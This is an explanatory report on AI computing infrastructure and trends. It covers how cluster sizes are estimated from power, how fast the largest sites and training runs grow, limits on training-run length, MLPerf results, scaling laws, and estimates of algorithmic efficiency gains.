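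Analysts usually have to work in reverse, estimating the number of chips from a site's power. If they knew only that the whole Colossus site had 300 MW, dividing by 1.4 kW per chip would give 214,000 chips. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI now multiplies chip power by 2.44 to get total power. Applying that factor to the H100's 700 W would give 176,000 chips. Both estimates are within about 12% of the true number.

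Guessing the wrong type of chip would cause a larger error. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in its stock-market filing that the first part of a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* treats this as server power and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW. The 110,000 chips have the computing power of 278,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed the site used H100s would have estimated only 172,000 H100-equivalents from the same 239 MW, or 38% too few. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site has, it assumes the types the owner was buying in the previous quarter. Some operators also cap their chips below the rated power to fit more into a site, and in those cases the formula underestimates the number of chips.

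### How fast have the largest sites grown?

To measure growth, Pilz and colleagues fitted exponential trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year and power use 2.0-fold. Power use grew more slowly than performance because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Companies owned about 40% of the recorded performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The leading system in 2025, Colossus, had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion.

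The United States had about 75% of the recorded performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. Most of the world's clusters are missing from the dataset, so these shares could easily be wrong. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a similar split using customs records and production data, which don't depend on anyone announcing a cluster. It estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

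Pilz and colleagues also extrapolated the trends from Colossus to 2030. Their projection for June 2026 can now be compared with Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 in the same month.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1.11 million | 20 million |
| Chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 440,000 | 2 million |
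| Power | 300 MW | 600 MW | 946 MW, without cooling | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | about $24.5 billion | $200 billion |

Colossus 2 had more than twice the projected computing power. Its hardware cost here is the share of Epoch AI's $35.8 billion total that normally goes to servers and networks. The record for the largest site moves in jumps, so one site doesn't refute a trend. Epoch AI estimates from ten data points that the record has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, the growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so 2.5-fold is still possible.

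The projection of 2 GW and 3 million H100-equivalents for the leading system in 2028 also looks reasonable. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach about 2.3 GW of IT power in the second quarter of that year. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by then. Growth to 9 GW in 2030 is much less certain. It would take the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and Pilz and colleagues expect power to limit growth before money or chip production does.

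Differences between the current leaders are often smaller than the error in the estimates. In September 2026, Colossus 2 ranked first with an estimated 946 MW. By November 6, New Carlisle, a site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had passed it with 1,037 MW. In a later update from Epoch AI, Colossus 2 ranks first again with 1,246 MW.

### How fast is total computing capacity growing?

Total chip sales are less jumpy, and they include chips at sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further during this period, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrived in volume.

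An earlier Epoch AI estimate found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are compatible because this one covers all existing chips, while the other covers only new ones. Suppose manufacturers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year and 6 in the second, and sales then grow 2.5-fold a year, to 15 and 37.5. The total rises from 7 units in the second year to 22 and then 59.5, which is growth of 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold. If sales kept growing at the same rate, growth in the total would gradually slow toward 2.5-fold.

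### What a site's size leaves out

H100-equivalents compare only the arithmetic speed of chips. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The measured performance gap between US and Chinese systems depends on the number format used. Pilz and colleagues find that US systems have 4.8 times the performance of Chinese ones in 16-bit arithmetic, but 7.7 times in H100-equivalents, which they calculate from the shortest number format each chip supports. The gap is probably larger in H100-equivalents because many of the chips in China gain less speed from shorter formats.

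Rankings by electrical power and by computing power can also differ. Epoch AI ranks New Carlisle second by electrical power, but Stargate Abilene has about 25% more H100-equivalents with about 20% less power because its chips are more efficient. Neither ranking shows whether a cluster's network is good enough to train one model on all its chips. Pilz and colleagues deliberately included systems with inadequate networks, reasoning that an owner could upgrade the network for perhaps 10–20% of the system's cost.

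The owner of a site may not be the company that uses it. SpaceXAI, the merged company's AI business, owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. Anthropic also shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding-tool maker Cursor. Assuming that the owner of the largest cluster is the developer with the most compute can therefore be a serious mistake. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much compute five leading developers use, regardless of who owns the chips.

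Even when the user is known, a satellite image can't show whether the chips are training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Power readings would help only a little. Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity, but a site can draw power without doing much work. *From Chips to Grids*, by the think tank interface, finds that clusters with many clients often run at only 30–40% utilisation, while their cooling and networks keep drawing power even when chips are idle.

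Pilz and colleagues estimated the cluster speed that each of the largest known training runs required by dividing the run's compute by its length, assuming 40% utilisation. From 2019 to 2025, the leading company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as those runs required. A cluster's size is therefore better evidence of the largest run a developer could attempt than of the runs it carries out.

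Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP fits this pattern. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in the second half of 2025, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Anthropic may have trained the models elsewhere, but an outsider who assumed it had used all of New Carlisle for three months would have overestimated the compute about ninefold.

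The error can go the other way when a developer combines several sites. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 across more than one cluster, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that campuses are rarely networked into a single cluster today, and that developers have demonstrated this only below the largest scale. If power limits the growth of single sites, training across sites will probably become more common, and the size of the largest site will matter less than a developer's total capacity.

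Announced capacity can be well above what a site can run. When Musk declared that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, a satellite image from Epoch AI showed cooling for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in January 2026 and 946 MW in June. Capacity can also fall. Colossus 1 dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 while its owner was replacing cooling equipment, and it recovered by November. A table of planned sites doesn't show these shortfalls and drops. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely, but delays remain common.

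### Measuring more than peak FLOP/s

Chips with the same peak FLOP/s can do very different amounts of useful work, because they often have to wait for data. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about one-seventh of the H100's computing power but performs about as well when running some models, because it can read its memory quickly. They cite an estimate of one million H20s, which count as about 140,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed but could replace nearly a million H100s on the most favourable workloads. By contrast, AMD's MI300X has a higher peak speed than the H100, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs, where performance also depends on the software.

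Counting memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, would correct part of this. Epoch AI finds that the total bandwidth of shipped chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than their arithmetic speed. But bandwidth is no better as a single measure. The count covers high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. A tracker based on that alone would miss chips that rely on memory inside the processor, such as those built by Groq and Cerebras.

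Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, from November 2026, combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. Inference means running a finished model. In agentic inference, the model works through long tasks in many steps and has to read a lot of earlier text. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Looking only at peak FLOP/s would therefore miss much of the growth in the number of agents that the world's chips could run.

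Using a fuller measure than peak FLOP/s makes less difference for text generation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* modelled how fast existing chips could generate text and calibrated the model against real measurements. It found that global capacity was more than tripling each year, close to the 3.3-fold annual growth in total peak computing power since 2022. Its estimate of the capacity itself was much less certain. At the end of 2025, the world's chips could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a large open-weight model, depending on how much text each request contained. Peak FLOP/s is easier to compare across years because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how people use the chips.

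Peak FLOP/s is a sensible basis for estimating how large a pretraining run a cluster could support, because utilisation differs fairly little between large runs if the chips have good software and a suitable network. It is a poorer guide to reinforcement learning, where fast memory speeds up the generation of practice attempts. A developer with fast memory could do more training than one with the same number of H100-equivalents and slower memory.

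## What does the length of a training run show?

Training compute depends on both the chips and how long the run lasts, and longer runs are one reason compute has grown so quickly.

Epoch AI has divided this growth into parts for frontier models released since 2018. Its *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those that were among the ten with the most training compute when they came out.

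| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips, a third to longer runs and the rest to faster chips. It compares these factors by their logarithms because they multiply.

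The three growth rates multiply to only 3.65, less than the direct estimate, because Epoch AI had to fit each trend to a different set of models. Some developers disclose their chips but not the length of the run, and others do the reverse. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, multiplying the figures for each model before fitting a trend, it got 4.27-fold growth, which is not significantly different from the direct estimate. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had data for only 22 models.

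Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher total of fivefold a year (range fourfold to sixfold) since 2020 for the five largest models at any time, but doesn't divide it into factors. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain because developers disclose so little about their newest models. Epoch AI separately estimates, from 38 models, that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If both figures are right, longer runs account for about a fifth of the recent growth instead of a third, and hardware accounts for more than it used to.

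### The longest useful run

Training runs can't get longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts a run commits itself to the chips and methods available at the time. If the run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better ones and finish at the same time with a better model.

Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a fixed date, and the useful training it can get per month for its money improves at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L years before the deadline, when each month of training was worth less by a factor of e^(−gL). So

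result ∝ L × e^(−gL)

Delaying the start by a short time d shortens the run by a fraction d/L but makes the remaining time more productive by a fraction g × d. The gain is larger than the loss as long as L is greater than 1/g, so the result peaks at L = 1/g.

The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly improvement factor. For fourfold improvement a year, g is 1.39 per year and the best length for a training run is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. For tenfold improvement, g is 2.30 and the best length is 5.2 months.

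The result falls fairly slowly as a run gets shorter or longer than the best length. A run half the best length achieves 82% of the best result, and one twice the best length achieves 74%. With fourfold yearly improvement, a three-month run gets two-thirds of the result of an 8.7-month run and occupies the chips for almost six months less. A developer with other uses for its chips could easily prefer the shorter run.

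*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) derived this limit and calculated it under several assumptions about what improves. If only chips get better, by about 32% a year, the limit is 3.6 years. Progress in algorithms reduces it to 1.2 years, and growing budgets reduce it further to 6.5 months, because a developer that waits can afford more chips. However, a developer may be able to add new chips during a run instead of waiting for the money, while algorithms are harder to change halfway. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case with growing budgets, new chips during the run and fixed algorithms, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

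The limit on a training run's length depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI has recalculated it by assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The combined improvement is about fourfold a year, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Both rates may now be too low. *Trends in AI* puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and Ho and colleagues' rough estimate for algorithms is sixfold. Together, these rates give an 8.9-fold improvement a year and a limit of 5.5 months.

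### When will runs stop getting longer?

If the 1.4-fold yearly trend continues, Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach a limit of 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, they would have reached a limit of 5.5 months around January 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes that no developer will train for more than a year, and expects runs to reach that limit in March 2029. It gives two 90% ranges for that date, the wider of which runs from 2026 to 2036.

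After that point, training compute can grow only through more chips, faster chips or better use of them. Epoch AI finds that the compute of frontier models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020. If all their training runs had lasted one year, it would have grown 3.2-fold a year, though this figure comes from only 19 models. Over three years, the largest run would grow 33-fold at the slower rate and 111-fold at the faster one.

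Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if growth in the world's total AI computing power slows towards 2.5-fold a year, the largest runs would need a rising share of all AI chips to sustain even 3.2-fold growth, which can't go on for long.

A more basic doubt about the limit is whether developers choose run lengths this way at all. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch AI, compares the theory with 95 actual runs. The chips in those runs were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. New chips come out only every one to two years, so waiting a few months to start a run would usually not have given the developer better hardware. The theory also assigns the full price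 of the chips to a single run, although the developer can keep using them afterwards.

The longest run in that dataset, from 2019, took six months. This is consistent with all but the shortest version of the limit, but also with many other theories. In a reply on the same page, Epoch AI accepts that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. It still expects a limit of about a year to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving this fast.

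That seems about right. The derivation is a good argument against expecting a three-year run, but it can't be used to predict whether a developer will train for three months or six, and nothing in particular has to happen in May 2027.

### Failures and lost time

The calendar length of a training run includes time when the cluster made no progress. Chips, cables and software fail, and because all the chips work on one job, a single fault can stop the whole run. The developer then restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and loses any progress made after that save.

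Meta's published logbook for OPT, its 2022 language model, shows how server failures can disrupt training. Sevilla and colleagues note that Meta couldn't train for more than one or two days at a time on 128 servers, because staff had to find and fix many of the failures by hand. If servers fail independently and at the same rate, a cluster a hundred times larger would stop every 15 to 30 minutes. Runs at today's scale therefore require more reliable equipment, automatic recovery and frequent saving of progress.

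The time lost to each failure matters as much as the number of failures. Suppose a cluster fails every 36 hours and each failure takes up three hours, two to repeat lost work and one to restart. The cluster then makes progress 92% of the time, so a 90-day run contains about 83 days of training. If it failed every 20 minutes and lost the same amount of time to each failure, it would make no progress.

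Engineers call the share of time that chips spend on useful work "goodput", a term NVIDIA also uses. It is easy to confuse with utilisation, which is the share of peak speed a cluster reaches while running properly. A cluster with 40% utilisation might still lose a tenth of its days to failures, so an outsider who applies that 40% to the full calendar length of the run will overestimate the training compute.

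Even without failures, runs of the same length can contain very different amounts of training, depending on the hardware and software. NVIDIA reports that software changes alone made its GB300 chips 1.27 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 within three months, bringing them to 6,338 tokens per second per chip. At that speed, 2,048 of these chips would process the model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text in about 13 days, whereas DeepSeek needed 54 days with the same number of H800s.

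Changes made during a training run can also lengthen it. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* reports a claim by members of the open research group EleutherAI that GPT-4 took longer to train because OpenAI switched hardware partway through. If so, part of the run's length was due to the switch and not the size of the model.

### MLPerf: fixing the result and timing the run

MLPerf Training is a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Entrants train the same model on the same data until it reaches a set quality, and the result is the time this takes. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, entrants normally repeat each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, which still leaves an uncertainty of very roughly 5% for most tests. The largest language models are so expensive to train that MLCommons asks for only three runs of the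 Llama 3.1 405B test and uses the median.

Measuring how long a model takes to reach a fixed target avoids one problem with counting FLOP. MLCommons (2026) reports that entrants in the June 2026 MLPerf round used several kinds of 4-bit arithmetic. A number format that makes each operation faster but slows learning can inflate a FLOP count, but it helps in MLPerf only if the model still reaches the target sooner.

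The results for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, show how much training time depends on the number of chips. The table combines times from NVIDIA's June 2025, November 2025 and June 2026 results. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, and Blackwell is its successor.

| Round | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 512 Hopper | 269 minutes | 2,300 |
| June 2025 | 512 Blackwell | 121 minutes | 1,030 |
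| November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 minutes | 850 |
| June 2026 | 8,192 Blackwell | 7.07 minutes | 970 |

Between the first row and the last, the training time fell 38-fold. Most of that came from using 16 times as many chips, and each chip did only 2.4 times as much useful work per minute. Reporting only the fastest time would greatly exaggerate how much the technology improved in a year.

Adding chips also brings diminishing returns. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports that the DeepSeek-V3 test took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 chips, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips made training only 2.7 times as fast and used 46% more chip time, though CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling. One likely reason is that the test allows about two text sequences per chip in each update at the largest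 scale, so the chips spend more of their time exchanging results.

Scaling works better at smaller sizes. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 to 1,024 of the new Rubin chips cut the time on the same test from 16 minutes to about four, an efficiency of about 97%. Comparing different chips in equal numbers is a cleaner measure of hardware progress than any record time. At 1,024 chips, NVIDIA (2026) gives 4.14 minutes for Rubin and 8.03 for the GB300.

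None of these entrants trained a whole model in minutes. The Llama test starts from Meta's finished model because MLCommons first tried a checkpoint from early in training, and the results varied too much from run to run. The finished model had nothing left to learn from the test data, so MLCommons changed how the software divides text into tokens and timed how long the model took to adapt.

The DeepSeek-V3 test also starts from a trained model and, as MLCommons (2026) explains, covers only a small part of full training. At the speed NVIDIA reports, 1,024 GB300 chips would process about 3 billion tokens in 8.03 minutes, which is 0.02% of the tokens DeepSeek used for pretraining. Even with perfect scaling and no failures, 8,192 of these chips would need more than three days to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, so NVIDIA's suggestion that such clusters can turn months of training into minutes or hours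 is misleading. Tests this short are also a poor measure of reliability, since most end before anything breaks.

### Why duration is harder to interpret now

Classically, a developer trains a model in one long run that starts from random parameters and ends with a release, but developers can also resume pretraining from an older checkpoint. If a developer trains a model for two months and later adds three weeks on newer text, the second release took three weeks counting only the new training, or almost three months counting all of it. The MLPerf test on Llama is an extreme case, adding seven minutes of training to a run that lasted up to 90 days, according to Epoch AI.

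Continued pretraining also weakens the argument for a limit on run length. A developer that resumes from a checkpoint keeps the benefit of its earlier training and can adopt newer methods that fit the existing model's design. A model's total training time could then grow well beyond 8.6 months without any single run lasting that long.

Long reinforcement learning stages add training time that more chips may not reduce. The model has to finish its attempts at a task before it can learn from them, and an attempt at a long task may take hours. Suppose a stage has 200 rounds of training, with six-hour attempts in each. If every round has to wait for the one before, the stage lasts at least 50 days, whether the cluster has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. More chips allow more attempts per round but don't shorten any of them. Developers can save time by overlapping the rounds, but the model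 then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself.

Faster chips may not shorten reinforcement learning as much as they shorten pretraining. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA found that Rubin was 1.4 times as fast per chip as the GB300 on a new reinforcement learning test and twice as fast on the DeepSeek-V3 pretraining test. NVIDIA used 64 chips for the first comparison and 1,024 for the second, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but a developer that times its whole training process will probably see a smaller gain than the pretraining result suggests.

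Outsiders often have to guess at durations from release dates, which can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. Two models released three months apart may come from overlapping runs, so the interval between releases doesn't limit how long either run took. The delay also affects comparisons of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model released three months after its training ends will appear to have used a third less compute than the trend for its release date. A constant delay would leave the estimated growth rate unchanged, but if delays grew longer, growth would appear to slow even if training compute were increasing as fast as before.

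## How closely does training compute track capability?

A developer that trains the same kind of model with ten times the compute can forecast the new model's pretraining loss quite accurately. Forecasts are much less accurate across developers or years, because the models then differ in many ways besides compute.

### Scaling laws

Researchers find the regular part of this relationship by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting a curve to their losses. Such a curve is called a scaling law. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has the form

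L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

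DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 for this model. With ten times the compute, split evenly between more parameters and more text, the predicted loss falls to 1.86, and with another tenfold increase it falls to 1.81. Each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E (1.69), so the absolute gains keep shrinking.

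Even here, the FLOP count alone doesn't determine the loss. A developer that put all of the first tenfold increase into parameters would get a loss of 1.89 instead of 1.86. Developers also deliberately depart from the best split between parameters and training text, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum.

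The constants apply only to one training recipe, a combination of data, model design and training settings. E also depends on the test text, because plainer text is easier to predict. Splitting words into tokens differently changes the loss per token. Better data filtering or a better method of adjusting the parameters can change A, B and both exponents. Two developers with the same N and D can therefore get different losses, and a law fitted to one developer's runs can't be used to forecast the other's.

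### Test scores across many models

Outsiders comparing models with different recipes usually plot test scores against estimated compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) did this for two benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP scored close to random guessing, and some did worse because they failed to interpret the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

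At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a doubling adds only 3.6 points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that gets about half of them right has a sampling error of roughly 3.5 points. The effect of doubling compute is therefore barely detectable on this benchmark, even if nothing else differs between the models.

Models trained with different amounts of compute usually differ in many other ways too. Denain notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute. Newer models also tend to use more compute, so fitting a line through all models mixes some of the gains from better methods into the apparent effect of compute. Ho and colleagues measured how much this matters on the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Within families of models that share a training recipe, a tenfold increase in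 compute adds 0.39 units. A line through every model with a compute estimate gives 0.51, about 30% steeper. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart.

Missing models also distort the line. Denain had no compute estimates for many of the best performers, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and these models are the most likely to lie far above the line.

### Task length

A LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared training compute with METR's time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about five times as long. The fit was loose, with an R² of 0.73, meaning that compute accounted for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Release date predicted task length better than compute did. When the analysis was limited to four GPT models,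 the fit was much better and tenfold compute corresponded to tasks 3.2 times as long, but four models are too few to establish much.

The post's analysis could not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, as the post acknowledges. For instance, Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could finish much longer tasks. One reply, apparently from someone on the METR team, attributes the loose fit partly to METR's selection of frontier models, which left out the small and weak ones that would have made the effect of compute easier to see.

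The author extended the fitted line to tasks that would take a person 100 years and got about 10^35 FLOP. At 719 minutes, the time horizon of the later model Claude Opus 4.6, the same line gives about 10^28 FLOP. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic probably trained this model with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, the line overestimated the compute by a factor of at least 100 within about two orders of magnitude of the models it was fitted to, and its projection of 10^35 FLOP deserves no weight.

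### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Much of that error comes from improvements in methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures these improvements by how much less compute is needed to reach the same capability. If a new recipe needs a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Effective compute is the training compute, in FLOP, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year.

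Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A developer trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and newer methods. From the scaling curve of its 2025 recipe, it works out that the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. So

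efficiency gain = 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

effective compute of the 2026 model = 3 × 10^25 × 3.3 ≈ 10^26 FLOP, in 2025 terms

Effective compute grew tenfold, although the developer performed only three times as many operations.

Nesov has made a rough guess of this kind about real models. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and methods that became available later in 2026 cut the compute needed to a third, then an equally capable new model would take 10^26 FLOP.

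### Why estimates of the yearly gain differ so much

Outsiders don't have a developer's internal scaling curves, so they have to infer the gain from released models. The sixfold yearly estimate by Ho and colleagues starts from the equation

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. The researchers estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Using that slope, they calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Raising b by 0.297 is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

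Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models have a slope of 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 models have a slope of 0.12, which implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

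Other choices matter too, as the table shows. The yearly figure for Patel and Han is a conversion of their six-year result.

| Source | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, slope from Llama families | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, slope from all models | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Ho and colleagues | Most efficient models, slope from Llama families | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
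| Ho and colleagues | Least compute needed to reach a fixed capability | 10-fold median (2 to 400) |
| Patel and Han | Small models trained with public recipes and data | 1.9-fold |

The fourth row shows catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after some model has first reached it. The same approach with a different capability index and models from 2023 to 2025 gives a 16-fold reduction a year using the median across capability levels, and nearly 60-fold using a weighted average. An older estimate of about threefold a year covers only pretraining up to 2023.

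Catching up is easier than leading because a developer that follows knows the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs. Estimates of efficiency gains based on catch-up also depend heavily on how efficient the first model was. According to Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month of progress would imply a yearly gain of 5^12, or 244 million-fold. The figure is so high because Grok 4 was an inefficient starting point, not because efficiency improved at that rate. Some of the apparent gain may also come from tuning to benchmarks, or from reasoning models that use less compute in training but more each time they answer.

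Catch-up rates are the right figures for estimating how soon a smaller developer could reproduce today's best model, but they are too high for forecasting the frontier, where nobody has a better model to copy. For frontier forecasts, the sixfold estimate is a reasonable central value, though the data do little to rule out threefold or twentyfold.

### Data or model design?

Patel and Han avoided the problem of undisclosed recipes by training their own models. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained combinations of old and new recipes and data with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They didn't use pretraining loss, which is less noisy, because it isn't comparable between models trained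 on different text.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data raised efficiency 12.0-fold and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, as the sum of separate data and recipe effects explained 88% of the variance in scores. Together, they multiply to a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

This is well below sixfold, partly because the experiment leaves out reinforcement learning and anything that developers keep secret. Its small scale also matters, since 10^26 FLOP is ten million times its 10^19 FLOP. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than the roughly 9 billion tokens in OpenWebText. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would have to go through OpenWebText more than 1,600 times. The experiment therefore can't show how much newer datasets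 help simply by being larger.

Experiments on small models may exaggerate the value of filtering training data. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to repeat it, which worsens the results.

The 3.7-fold figure is probably too low for large models, because many improvements in model design keep very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Those problems barely arise at 10^19 FLOP, so solving them saves little. The result is good evidence that data quality matters a lot in small models, but the 12.0 to 3.7 ratio shouldn't be applied to frontier models.

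### Gains that appear only at large scale

An improvement is scale-dependent if the saving grows with the size of the run. In terms of the equation above, it raises the slope k as well as, or instead of, b. Suppose a new recipe has a slope 10% higher than the old one, and the two perform equally at 10^20 FLOP. To match the new recipe at a compute of F, the old one needs 10^20 × (F / 10^20)^1.1, so

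efficiency gain = (F / 10^20)^0.1

The gain from the new recipe is 1 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.2 at 10^25 and 4 at 10^26. The recipe would therefore look useless in a small experiment but like a major advance to a developer with a large cluster.

Scale-dependence biases estimates of algorithmic progress in both directions. Small experiments miss gains that appear only at larger scales. Comparisons of frontier models include those gains but count all of them as algorithmic progress, although some appeared only because the developer had more compute. If researchers had discovered the recipe in this example when the largest runs used 10^22 FLOP, it would at first have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. After a thousandfold increase in compute, that factor would have doubled to 3.2 without anyone improving the recipe.

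Davidson's correction is for the developer in the 2026 example to also train a model with the new methods but only the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. The difference is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods often enough to keep the bias small, but outsiders could check this only if the companies published such measurements.

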